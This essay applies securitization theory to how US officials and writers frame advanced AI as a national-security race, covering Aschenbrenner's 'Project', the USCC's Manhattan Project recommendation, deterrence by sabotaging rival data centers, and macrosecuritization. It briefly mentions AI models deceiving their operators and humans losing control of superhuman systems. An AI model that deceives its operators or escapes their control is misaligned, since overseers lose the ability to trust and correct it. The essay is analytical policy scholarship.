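# Securitization of AI: How National Security Framing Affects Public Deliberation on Safety

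## Securitization theory: how an issue leaves ordinary politics

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival and to accept measures outside ordinary politics to deal with it. Ordinary politics here means decision by open debate, legislation, published rules and review, where people may trade one good against another. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, who were colleagues at the Conflict and Peace Research Institute in Copenhagen. Wæver set out the core idea in a 1995 book chapter. In 1998 he, Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed it into a general framework in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which most later writers cite.

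Scholars have applied the theory to terrorism, migration, climate change and, recently, artificial intelligence. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies it to the United States, where officials increasingly frame AI as a matter of national security and bodies such as the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency have become involved in overseeing it. Whether this changes how a society deliberates about the dangers of AI depends on the effects of the security label, which are the theory's main subject.

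### Security as a speech act

In the 1980s many scholars wanted to widen the concept of security beyond armies to include the environment, welfare and migration. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), objected that they had kept two assumptions of the tradition they were criticizing: that security exists independently of what anyone says about it, and that more of it is always better. He dropped both assumptions and used an idea from the philosophy of language, the speech act, to explain what makes something a security problem. A speech act is an utterance that does something instead of describing it. For example, someone who says "I promise" has thereby promised. Wæver argued that when a representative of the state calls a development a security problem, the representative likewise moves it into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means are necessary to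 block it.

The word "security" carries so much weight because of its history in war. A state that loses a war may lose the ability to decide anything else, so while the war lasts, winning it comes before everything else. Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, observed that going to war is a political decision, but that a government already at war has to follow war's own logic, which pushes each side to commit all it has. Wæver extended this logic beyond military conflict, arguing that any development can take on the same priority if a government can present it as deciding whether the state survives.

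In his earlier chapter, Wæver wrote that something is by definition a security problem when elites declare it to be one. The 1998 book added a second step, so that an actor argues that an existential threat is urgent and a significant audience then accepts the argument. As the article *WMD, WMD, WMD* points out, declaring and convincing are different kinds of act in the terms of J. L. Austin, the philosopher who first analysed speech acts. A speaker makes a promise just by saying it, but convincing somebody is an effect of what the speaker says, and it can fail however well the speaker performs.

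The founders never fully resolved this tension. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver that keeps both sides of it, describing securitization as a successful speech act that builds a shared understanding within a political community. Vuori defends the older reading, in which the utterance itself is the act, partly because it keeps speakers responsible for invoking security. The two-step version seems more useful for studying actual cases, since researchers can check whether anyone accepted the claim.

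### The parts of a security claim

The securitizing actor is the person or body that makes the claim, usually a head of government, a minister or an agency, because the claim needs authority behind it. The referent object is what the actor says needs protection. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* (Wertman and Kaunert, 2023) defines it as what people see as existentially threatened and as having a legitimate claim to survive. For Wæver in 1995, this was mainly the state. He allowed a similar logic for societies, but he thought that talk of "individual security" or "global security" would stretch the concept to cover the whole political agenda. The 1998 book was more permissive. It distinguished five sectors, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists as military, environmental, economic, societal and political. Survival means something different in each. For example, a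 language or a national identity can die out while the state survives. Some later claims take humanity as the referent object, which Buzan and Wæver call macrosecuritization.

Wertman and Kaunert describe "existential threat" as a code name for a danger so severe and acute that it threatens the foundations of the existing order. A minister makes a securitizing move by warning that a foreign supplier's dominance will leave the country unable to govern itself, provided the warning also serves to win consent for extraordinary measures. A warning that the supplier's dominance will cost jobs does not describe an existential threat, even if the losses would be grave.

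Extraordinary measures break or suspend the rules that would otherwise apply. E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* quotes the 1998 book on emergency measures "beyond rules that would otherwise bind". Examples include secrecy and the use of emergency powers. A measure does not qualify just because it is expensive or severe, since a legislature can vote for a very large and harsh programme by its usual procedure.

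The audience is whoever must accept a securitizing move for it to become a securitization. The theory's founders left this part the least developed, and Wertman and Kaunert try to improve it by distinguishing two kinds of audience. A legal audience has a role under the state's rules, such as a parliament whose vote the law requires. A political audience has a role because the actor, or the audience itself, believes its consent matters. These can be different groups. A president who acts under an old emergency statute may need no new vote but still depend heavily on the goodwill of a party, an army or an industry.

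Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also list conditions that make success more likely. The story should include an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out. The speaker should hold a position that leads the audience to take such a claim seriously. It also helps if the alleged threat resembles things people already fear, which is why an alarm about tanks at the border spreads faster than one about soil erosion. In *Variations of riskification*, a study of how European cities adapt to climate change, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) find that a security claim may stall or change where several ministries share responsibility for a field, where people in the field have long lived with a danger, or where an established industry resists the new description.

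### The distance between a claim and its acceptance

The theory places issues on a scale. The state does not deal with issues at one end, and nobody debates them in public. Politicized issues, in the middle, belong to public policy and need government decisions and money. Securitized issues, at the far end, are those that an actor has lifted above politics with the audience's agreement. A textbook chapter from E-International Relations, an online publisher, stresses that a claim the audience rejects remains only a securitizing move.

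Climate change is the standard example of an issue that has seen many securitizing moves but, by this measure, has not been securitized. Politicians have called it a security threat for decades, but Oels (2012) reviewed the research and found no evidence of undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures in response. Oels concluded that the securitization of climate change had failed by the Copenhagen School's standard.

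In *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, Floyd argues that the standard for success is flawed because scholars set it, whereas a theory that treats security as socially constructed should let practitioners decide what counts as success. She proposes that securitization succeeds when an actor declares a threat, the actor or someone under the actor's instruction then changes behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by citing the threat. This definition doesn't require an audience to consent or anyone to break a rule.

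The choice between the two standards affects which cases count as securitization. In 1947 President Truman asked Congress for aid to Greece and Türkiye and justified the request by the global threat of communism. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts this among the fear appeals that worked, since Truman got the money and later funding for the reconstruction of Western Europe. On Floyd's criterion that is a successful securitization. It is harder to classify on the older, stricter standard, because a congressional vote on a budget request is ordinary politics. Floyd's criterion describes well what security officials do from day to day, but it would also make nearly every defence appropriation a securitization, and it leaves out the Copenhagen School's original concern, the setting aside of rules. The stricter standard is therefore better suited to a question about public deliberation.

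### An example: Eastern Europe before 1989

Wæver developed his account using the communist states of Central and Eastern Europe, where every part of the theory is easy to find. The securitizing actors were the ruling parties. The referent object was officially the socialist order, but Wæver writes that in practice "order" was tied to the survival of both the system and its elites. The threat came from the states' own populations and from abroad. Because these regimes had little legitimacy at home, they regarded almost any contact between their societies and the West as potentially destabilizing, while Western governments, which were more secure internally, continued to define security in largely military terms. The extraordinary measures ranged from repression at home to, as a last resort, armed intervention by an ally's tanks.

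Surprisingly, the audience these regimes needed to convince was a small inner circle rather than the public. They had to sustain a shared view of the world within that circle, whose members would then mobilize the apparatus. After each crisis the old leader fell, a new one called for the restoration of order, and the elite united.

Western advocates of détente, the easing of East-West tension in the 1970s, tried to make Eastern governments less likely to treat contact with the West as a security threat. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, argued for stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome it, because a regime that felt less threatened would have fewer excuses to treat visitors, trade or talk of human rights as matters of survival. Much of the human rights diplomacy in the Helsinki Accords of 1975 amounted to bargaining over how far Eastern governments might go in using extraordinary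 means against such contacts. Wæver calls this a negotiated desecuritization, a return of issues from exceptional treatment to ordinary politics.

Then in 1989 the claim stopped working. When the final crisis came, nobody in the leadership wanted to call the others to order. Poor economic performance contributed to this, but in Wæver's view it cannot by itself explain the timing, since the regimes had long lacked popular legitimacy. They had only recently lost the support of their own elites. The explanation is persuasive but retrospective. Wæver admits that analysts of speech acts, himself included, did not foresee the collapse, and that the strategy of détente did not directly cause it.

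### Why the theory gives no verdict on the threat

An analyst cannot use securitization theory to determine whether a threat is real. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain, calling an issue securitized means that someone persuasively portrayed it as a danger to survival, whether or not the portrayal was true. The theory's founders left this question out on purpose. Wæver argued that all attempts to define a people's "objective interests" had failed, in reply to critics of national security policy, who often say that elites present their own interests as security and that the people's authentic security is something else. The omission is also practical, because the same sequence of claim, acceptance and exception can follow a real danger or an invented one, and an analyst who first had to establish which it was would seldom get to study the sequence.

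Taureck (2006), in *Securitization theory and securitization studies*, defends the theory against moral criticism by arguing that it is meant as a tool for practical security analysis. That seems right, but it means that finding an issue has been securitized does not show that securitizing it was wrong. Few people would blame a government for securitizing an invasion by a foreign army. Judging whether a given exception is justified requires separate criteria, which theorists of "just securitization" have since tried to supply.

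The founders nonetheless had a general preference, which Wæver summed up as "less security, more politics!" His main reason is that naming a security problem benefits the state's elites, because the state thereby claims a special right and its elites have the final say on how far that right extends. Wæver traces this idea to Hobbes, who held that a sovereign charged with keeping the peace must also judge what the peace requires. Pressing such a power for change it doesn't want, Wæver writes, is like playing a game in which the opponent can alter the rules at any time. Barquet and colleagues describe how policy moves out of the usual legislative procedures and into more opaque ones that political executives and security agencies control.

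Another reason is that the security label often fits badly. The concept developed around conflicts between hostile parties, so it implies an enemy and a state defending itself. Environmental damage is mostly unintentional, and Wæver doubted that a vocabulary of threat and defence would help address it. He also rejected the assumption that security is the opposite of insecurity. Both words imply that a security problem exists, and "security" means that there is also a response to it. He considered it better still if the question of security did not arise.

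The security label can, however, mobilize support. Buzan conceded that calling environmental problems a security matter is useful for signalling danger and setting priorities, and Truman's success with Congress is further evidence. But the label can also cause harm later, including to people it was never aimed at. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Truman's emphasis on a global communist threat fed the rise of Senator Joseph McCarthy, whose hunt for communists ruined lives across the country and unfairly targeted members of Truman's own administration.

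### Threat framing and risk framing

Officials often describe dangers without naming an enemy or declaring an emergency. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) argued that such language follows its own logic. In this account, a threat is a direct cause of harm, such as a missile in flight, while a risk is a condition that makes harm possible, such as a low coastline without flood defences. A speaker who uses threat framing therefore names an adversary and calls for defence, while one who uses risk framing describes conditions that could cause harm and calls for long-term precaution.

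Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, built the distinction into a scheme for comparing governments. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted it for AI, with ordinary politics as a third column:

| | Threat framing | Risk framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something valued: an existential threat | Conditions that could lead to harm | A matter that government can measure and adjust |
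| What the speaker calls for | Defence against an external threat | Better governance and more resilience | The greatest benefit, through trade-offs |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution and safety margins | Giving up some of one good for another |

Real texts fit these categories less neatly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts on AI from government, technical organizations and the press, and counted how often themes occurred together. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once, whereas "militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times, so there appear to be two distinct ways of talking about AI. But "security" occurred with "risk" more often (145 times) than with "threat" (90 times), so a reader can tell little from that word alone about which logic a document follows.

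Scholars disagree about whether risk framing is a mild form of securitization or something else. Corry separates the two to keep the meaning of securitization precise. Rhinard and colleagues treat risk framing as a type of securitization, and in a comparison of Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands they found evidence of risk-oriented securitization that governments presented as business as usual. Corry's distinction is clearer when the question is whether someone suspended a rule. But scholars who use the broader definition are right that risk framing can also shrink public debate. Barquet and colleagues found that in Dordrecht, Halmstad, Stavanger and Bergen, the language of risk depoliticized climate change by making it a matter for specialists with models and monitoring systems and obscuring wider social questions.

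### Security made by routine

The accounts so far begin with somebody making a claim, and another group of scholars thinks this misses much of how security comes about. *European non-traditional security theory* associates their approach, which it calls insecuritization theory, with Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans. Bigo's work focuses more on police officers, border guards and data analysts than on presidents. Thierry Balzacq has made a related case that a policy instrument, such as a database or a screening procedure, can carry an assumption about who is dangerous long after people have forgotten the argument for it.

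Frontex, the European Union's border agency, is a frequent example. According to research recounted in *Fortifying Digital Europe* (Lingevičius 2025), the EU avoided openly securitizing its borders and relied on risk analysis instead. The study uses Bigo's phrase "governmentality of unease", which roughly means governing by managing constant low-level worry, and describes the result as incremental normalization. In such a case, officials repeat a practice until it becomes routine, without any leader announcing an emergency.

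The approach captures exceptions that an office introduced without a speech, which anyone who studies only speeches will miss. On its own, though, it doesn't clearly define where securitization stops, since almost any work by a security agency might qualify. It also makes it harder to assign responsibility, an ability Vuori wants to protect. One way to keep the benefit without the vagueness is to start from the rule and work back to the speech, if there was one.

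### Four questions for any case

1. Which rule would normally apply? It may be a statute, a published procedure, a duty to disclose, a right of appeal or a settled custom. If nobody set a rule aside, the case belongs to ordinary politics, however alarming the language around it. Truman's aid request stops here.

2. Who set it aside? The answer should be an office or a person where possible. Where a practice grew up gradually, it is whoever had the authority to end the practice and let it run.

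3. On what security ground? The ground may be a named adversary or a more diffuse risk, and it may appear in a speech, a legal filing or an internal instruction. If officials acted for commercial or administrative reasons, then securitization does not explain what they did, even if the effect on the public is the same.

4. Who accepted this? A vote or a court ruling shows the acceptance of a legal audience. The acceptance of a political audience is harder to establish, and may show only in compliance or in the absence of protest. Silence is poor evidence when the measure itself is secret, because people can neither accept nor reject what they have not heard of.

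## How advanced AI came to be described as a contest for national survival

American officials treated AI as a national security matter for some years before the language of survival became common. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body created by Congress in 2018 and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, shaped this earlier framing. In its interim report of November 2019, the commission adopted the principle that global leadership in AI is a national security priority. It made the full argument in its final report of March 2021.

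In their report, the members warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that China could overtake it as the leading AI power within a decade. They wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and they asked Congress to double federal spending on non-defence AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wrote at length about testing military systems, protecting civil liberties and keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. The report has an adversary and a deadline, but the members mainly wanted to protect American leadership, which the country could lose and still exist. Nearly everything they asked for would have gone through Congress as an ordinary bill or budget line.

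### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

The stronger claim reached a wide audience through *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a book-length essay published in June 2024 by a former member of the OpenAI team that studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Aschenbrenner argues that if steady past trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency continued, AGI would arrive by about 2027. AGI systems could then do AI research themselves, make a decade of progress in about a year, and produce superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Whoever had it first would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. In this race, he writes, "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

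Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The objection also matters for the security claim, because a danger three years away may not leave time for hearings and legislation, as one twenty years away would.

Aschenbrenner gave an even shorter deadline for espionage, predicting in a passage reproduced in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That window closed in June 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right, because neither the thief nor the victim would have much reason to disclose a theft. Axios also noted that Aschenbrenner invests in AI, which gives him a stake in people believing the forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast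 wrong.

His remedy is "The Project", a government-led AGI effort that he expects by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence". The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge their work into it, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the core researchers would move into a secure facility like those agencies use for classified material. Aschenbrenner compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relations with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls it the largest peacetime nationalization in American history, and notes that a few pages earlier Aschenbrenner claims to "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement" in industry. Dubach's label is too strong if the companies keep their owners, but a merger that the government expects and pays for is not very voluntary.

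Aschenbrenner seems to be both predicting the Project and asking for it, and it is often hard to tell the two apart. The combination is persuasive because if the state is going to take over anyway, the only open question is whether it does so early and competently. Options such as a negotiated pause then hardly come up, which is one of the complaints in *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies securitization theory to his argument. He does address safety, in a chapter on controlling superhuman systems. He calls this an unsolved technical problem and warns that failure could easily be catastrophic.

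### The Commission's first recommendation

The Project soon had an official counterpart. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on the security implications of trade and economic relations with China, so its members view every technology, including AI, as part of a rivalry with China. All twelve members approved the 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published that November. They marked ten as the most important and put AGI first, ahead of export controls and China's trade status.

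The USCC asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. "Racing" implies that a rival is already competing, and "acquiring" implies that AGI, like a bomb, is something a country either has or lacks. The request defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Lovely pointed out in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that these are different standards, so it is unclear what would count as success. USCC staff were still citing this 2024 definition in March 2026, in *Two Loops*, a paper on China's open AI models.

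The commissioners proposed two specific powers:

- **Multiyear contracts.** Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally votes money a year at a time, which gives it a regular chance to change its mind. A long contract commits the government past the next vote, and cancelling it usually costs money.

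- **A DX rating.** The secretary of defense would give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" the top rating in the system that ranks defence orders. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, describes this as a way to secure national priority for the project. A supplier that holds a DX order must fill it before lower-rated defence orders and before any commercial order. If a hospital group and the AGI programme needed the same servers, the hospital group would wait. The commissioners did not specify which items they meant, and the phrase could cover anything from chips to cooling equipment.

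The commission did not say how much money the government should spend. Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, reported for Reuters that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies. The commission also did not say which agency would run the programme, who would own the resulting system or what would make the government stop.

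Most of the evidence about AI in the supporting chapter, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), shows the United States ahead. One estimate put Chinese firms about five years behind the leaders in mass production of the most advanced logic chips. Three American companies held 67 percent of the world cloud market, against roughly 8 percent for China's three largest. Alibaba's chairman said in April 2024 that Chinese firms trailed their American peers in AI by at least two years. The trend gave the commissioners some grounds for worry. China's share of elite AI researchers rose from under 3 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 65 to 57 percent. By mid-2024, some analysts rated two Chinese models close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model.

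The military evidence is more limited. In a sample of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, 119 appeared to concern AI directly, mostly for autonomous vehicles and for intelligence and surveillance. The commissioners warn that the sample is small and out of date.

None of this is evidence about AGI. To justify a crash programme, the commissioners would have had to argue that AGI was feasible soon, that China was trying to build it, that the first country to succeed would have a lasting advantage, and that private companies would not build it in time without the government. Their chapter supports only the third claim, with a general remark about first-mover advantages. Lovely found that every mention of AGI in the 793-page report is in the recommendations. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nonetheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

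Lovely compares this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead that did not exist. The comparison may overstate the case, since Lovely concedes that China could be racing without the report showing it. The Commission also receives classified briefings and sends Congress a classified annex. But the briefing topics that the commissioners give as examples, such as Taiwan's priorities and the business climate in Hong Kong, do not include AI. If the evidence is in the annex, the public cannot check the most important premise.

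The recommendation does not address safety. The commissioners ask for no testing before use and no research on control, and they set no conditions for slowing the programme. Elsewhere in the chapter they discuss safety mainly as an aspect of Chinese conduct. A box of about a page covers China's part in international talks on AI risk, including a closed meeting with American officials in Geneva in May 2024, and its reluctance to limit military uses. Another passage says Chinese regulators make companies prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions to show that a model gives "safe" answers. The commissioners present this as censorship that may hold Chinese AI back, which is fair, since much of what the regulators check is political. They do not consider what tests an American system should pass, although in the same list of ten priorities they urge Congress to let regulators order recalls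 of hazardous Chinese consumer goods.

The omission fitted the politics of the moment. Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reported that both parties broadly wanted to outcompete China, and that neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate the AI industry much.

### The case for treating AI as a matter of survival

The commissioners left most of their case unargued, but others have argued it well, starting with the military stakes. Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps two or three decades won the ground campaign in 100 hours. He reasons that if AI can compress decades of weapons research into a few years, a small lead in AI could become a military lead of that size. Nuclear weapons might not protect the weaker side, because they deter only if some of them can survive a first strike. The USCC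 notes that Chinese military experts already see AI-assisted surveillance as useful for tracking an adversary's nuclear submarines and land-based missiles.

The second danger is theft. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project might work, China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. Outsiders can't easily verify this, but the incentives make it plausible. A company pays the full cost of guarding its model, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on others, so a company left to itself will probably spend too little on security. Aschenbrenner wants the labs to meet the security standard of the B-21 bomber programme.

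Another fear is what an authoritarian government could do with a lead in AI. A dictator today depends on soldiers, police and officials who may refuse an order or desert, as communist elites did in 1989. A regime whose surveillance and weapons ran on obedient AI would need far fewer such people.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead over rivals would help prevent accidents. If two countries are level, neither can stop after an alarming test result without falling behind, but a country two years ahead can use some of that time to make its system safe.

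These arguments support different policies. The argument from theft is the strongest and holds whether or not anyone is racing, but it justifies only better security, which a government could require by published regulation. The argument about safety margins works only if the leader spends its lead on safety, and nothing in the Commission's recommendation would ensure that. The fear of unchecked power also applies to a government project at home. Dubach quotes Aschenbrenner's reassurance that American checks and balances have lasted more than 200 years. They have, but governments use claims of national survival to loosen such checks.

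### Deterrence in place of a crash programme

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy", which opposes a Manhattan Project for AI but argues in terms of security throughout. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Schmidt's position had shifted somewhat since 2021, when the commission he chaired worried about leadership and budgets.

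"Superintelligence Strategy" objects that a crash program assumes the other side will not try to stop it. A huge data center complex is hard to hide. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain permanent superiority, or to lose control of a dangerous system, they would have every reason to act first. The paper predicts that they would begin with spying, move on to cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. The United States could do the same to China. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already roughly describes the situation. It recommends that governments make the standoff stable, for instance by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centers away from cities.

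They add two policies, nonproliferation and competitiveness. The first would use export licensing, chip tracking and tighter security at the labs to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and hostile states. The second would include making more AI chips at home, so that a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan could not cut off the supply.

The objection to the Manhattan Project seems right, and it is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on a rival not interfering as the decisive project nears completion. The proposed alternative also has a weakness. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual and much of it consists of ideas that satellites cannot photograph, so a government might misjudge when a rival is close. A false alarm could then start the conflict that the doctrine is meant to prevent.

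Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang differ sharply from the Commission on safety. They list loss of control over AI as a catastrophic danger alongside terrorism and a rival's dominance, and they treat fear of losing control as one of the motives for sabotage. However, they still leave the remedy to intelligence services and armed forces.

### The Genesis Mission

The wartime comparison reached presidential policy on November 24, 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research. The order describes a race for global technology dominance and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Its instructions are milder than its opening language. Trump directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform, to identify at least twenty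 scientific challenges within 60 days, and to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them within 270 days. The challenges are to come from fields including biotechnology, nuclear fusion and semiconductors.

The order's goal is not AGI, and its funding has to come from money that Congress has appropriated. It provides for vetting users and protecting classified data, but the department's national laboratories, several of which design or maintain nuclear weapons, have long worked under such rules. The comparison with the wartime project mainly gives a large research programme some prestige.

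### Which texts make a securitizing move

Set side by side, the five texts differ most in what they present as threatened and in what they ask for.

| Text | Actor | Threat | Referent object | Urgency | Measures sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, final report | Congressional advisory body | China overtaking the United States in AI | American leadership and security | Ready by 2025 | Research money, new offices, testing |
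| *Situational Awareness* | Former lab researcher | China gaining superintelligence; loss of control | The "free world" | AGI by about 2027 | Government project, secret research |
| USCC recommendation | Congressional advisory body | Chinese technological progress | American economic and military leadership | A race, with no date | Crash programme, DX rating, long contracts |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | Safety researcher and two technology executives | A rival's dominance, terrorism, loss of control | States and humanity | Before any state nears superintelligence | Sabotage as deterrence, chip and weight controls |
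| Genesis Mission order | President | Losing a technology race | American technological dominance | Deadlines in days | Shared research platform |

*Situational Awareness* is a full securitizing move. Aschenbrenner says outright that survival is at stake, names an enemy, and wants the most important AI research classified. "Superintelligence Strategy" also qualifies. Although it aims to prevent a race, it asks readers to accept sabotage of another country's laboratories as a normal instrument of policy. Its proposals for chip licensing and domestic factories would be ordinary politics on their own.

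The 2021 report and the Genesis order borrow the language of war, but their measures would still make sense as science and defence policy without it.

The Commission's recommendation is hard to classify, but it is best described as an incomplete securitizing move, because it proposes exceptional measures without stating an existential threat to justify them. The commissioners wrote that China's progress threatens American economic and military leadership and could tip the global balance of power, but not that it threatens the country's existence. The idea of survival enters only through the term "Manhattan Project", which evokes a war for survival without anyone having to argue that the country is in one. The measures are exceptional in effect, since a DX rating puts a project's orders ahead of other customers' and long contracts weaken Congress's yearly vote on funding. However, the commissioners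 asked Congress to grant these powers publicly, through legislation.

Lawmakers in Washington still describe AI as a race. Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, reported that members of both parties at a congressional hearing in June 2026 supported keeping the American lead. The USCC has also turned to other parts of the rivalry. The topics of its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) include undersea competition, the uses of data, and the "AI tech stack" (the layers of hardware and software on which AI runs).

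Between 2021 and 2025, the strongest claims came from the people with the least authority to act on them. Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang held no office, and the Commission could only advise. Trump could give orders, and he used the wartime comparison when he ordered the Genesis Mission, which was fairly modest.

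## Whose survival is at stake: the nation or humanity

Anyone who describes AI as a threat to survival has to decide whose survival they mean. The USCC was concerned with the United States and Aschenbrenner with the "free world", while many AI scientists are concerned with everyone, Chinese citizens included. A government that wants to protect the nation from China will try to get and keep a lead, while one that wants to protect humanity from AI may prefer that both countries slow down.

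### Security claims on behalf of humanity

The Copenhagen School at first paid most attention to what it calls the middle level of world politics, where states and other organized groups treat each other as friends or enemies. Individuals are below that level and the international system is above it. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) restate why the school expects most securitization to happen at the middle level. Organized groups can easily present each other as threats, whereas anyone speaking for individuals or for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. But Buzan and Wæver also argue that the school had overlooked a good deal above the middle level, and they introduce the term macrosecuritization to describe it.

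In a macrosecuritization, one very large threat shapes many smaller ones. During the Cold War, governments everywhere interpreted local quarrels as part of the contest between communism and the West, which often limited how far allies could pursue quarrels with each other. Each side claimed to defend a way of life that any country could adopt. Aschenbrenner's "free world" belongs to this type, since it is larger than a state and smaller than humanity. This section uses the term more narrowly, for cases in which the referent object is humanity itself.

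Humanity is hard to defend in politics. No government represents it, so anyone who wants extraordinary measures on its behalf has to persuade the most powerful states. It also has no outsiders to define itself against. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, following Buzan and Wæver, suggest that states and civilizations persist as referent objects because each faces a definite "other", which strengthens its members' sense of identity.

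A change of referent object can reverse the case for a measure even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose an American lab finds a way to make AI models less likely to deceive their operators. An official who wants to protect the nation may keep the method secret because it would help China deploy its own models with confidence. An official who wants to protect humanity would publish it for the same reason. The first official would likewise see foreign inspectors in an American data center as an intrusion, while the second would find them reassuring.

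### Sears on why great powers fail to act

Political scientist Nathan Sears's doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, examines why states so often fail to act against dangers that could end human civilization. According to its abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete. They may reach a consensus on extraordinary action if they adopt a humanity framing, but when national framings prevail, they put their own power and security ahead of everyone's survival because they fear "the Other" more than the danger.

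Sears names three conditions that determine which framing prevails: how stable the distribution of power between states is, how much influence the domestic groups making security claims have over their governments, and what leaders believe about the threat. His main case studies are the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942-1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968-1972) and artificial intelligence (from 2014). *Against Aschenbrenner* lists seven other cases he examined: nuclear proliferation, nuclear winter, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, global warming, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. It counts four of the ten as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, non-proliferation and biological weapons.

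National framings therefore win often, but not always. The evidence is also weaker than a list of ten cases suggests. The AI case is not independent evidence for a prediction about AI. Without it, there are two main cases with a known outcome, and one of those partly succeeded.

Sears's definition of failure causes a further difficulty. He says macrosecuritization fails when someone with a legitimate voice presents a danger as existential for humanity and proposes extraordinary action, but states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". Gideon Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner* concluded from this that national framings are "definitionally" dangerous, because they lead to macrosecuritization failure, which means that the danger remains. One reader objected that a definition cannot prove facts about the world. Futerman admitted that he had worded the point poorly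 and that he could imagine effective action even where macrosecuritization had failed.

Futerman's wording is only part of the problem, because Sears's definition combines two outcomes that can occur separately: whether states accept the claim and whether the danger shrinks. States might accept that AI threatens humanity and then sign a treaty that does not work. They might also reject the claim but reduce the danger anyway through product standards and liability law. The Copenhagen School would consider only whether states accept the claim. Once these outcomes are separated, Sears's finding is an empirical claim that great powers respond less adequately to shared dangers when they think in national terms. To test it, a researcher would have to classify the framing in each case without knowing how the case ended.

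Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, explain the same failures differently. Their judgment is more severe than Futerman's, since they conclude that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. They blame the system of sovereign states. A claim on behalf of humanity tends to turn into a challenge to that system, and officials who work within it come to "eternalize" the danger, or treat it as something humanity can live with indefinitely.

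*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but emphasizes timing more. When a dangerous technology is new, people disagree about whether it threatens everyone. By the time they agree, institutions depend on it and it is very hard to give up. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, adds that nuclear deterrence makes major war rarer but far worse, so each generation enjoys the benefit and passes most of the risk to later ones. AI could follow this pattern if each new model brought large, immediate profits and only a small chance of disaster. A humanity framing would then have to succeed early, while the technology was still easy to give up.

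### Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner

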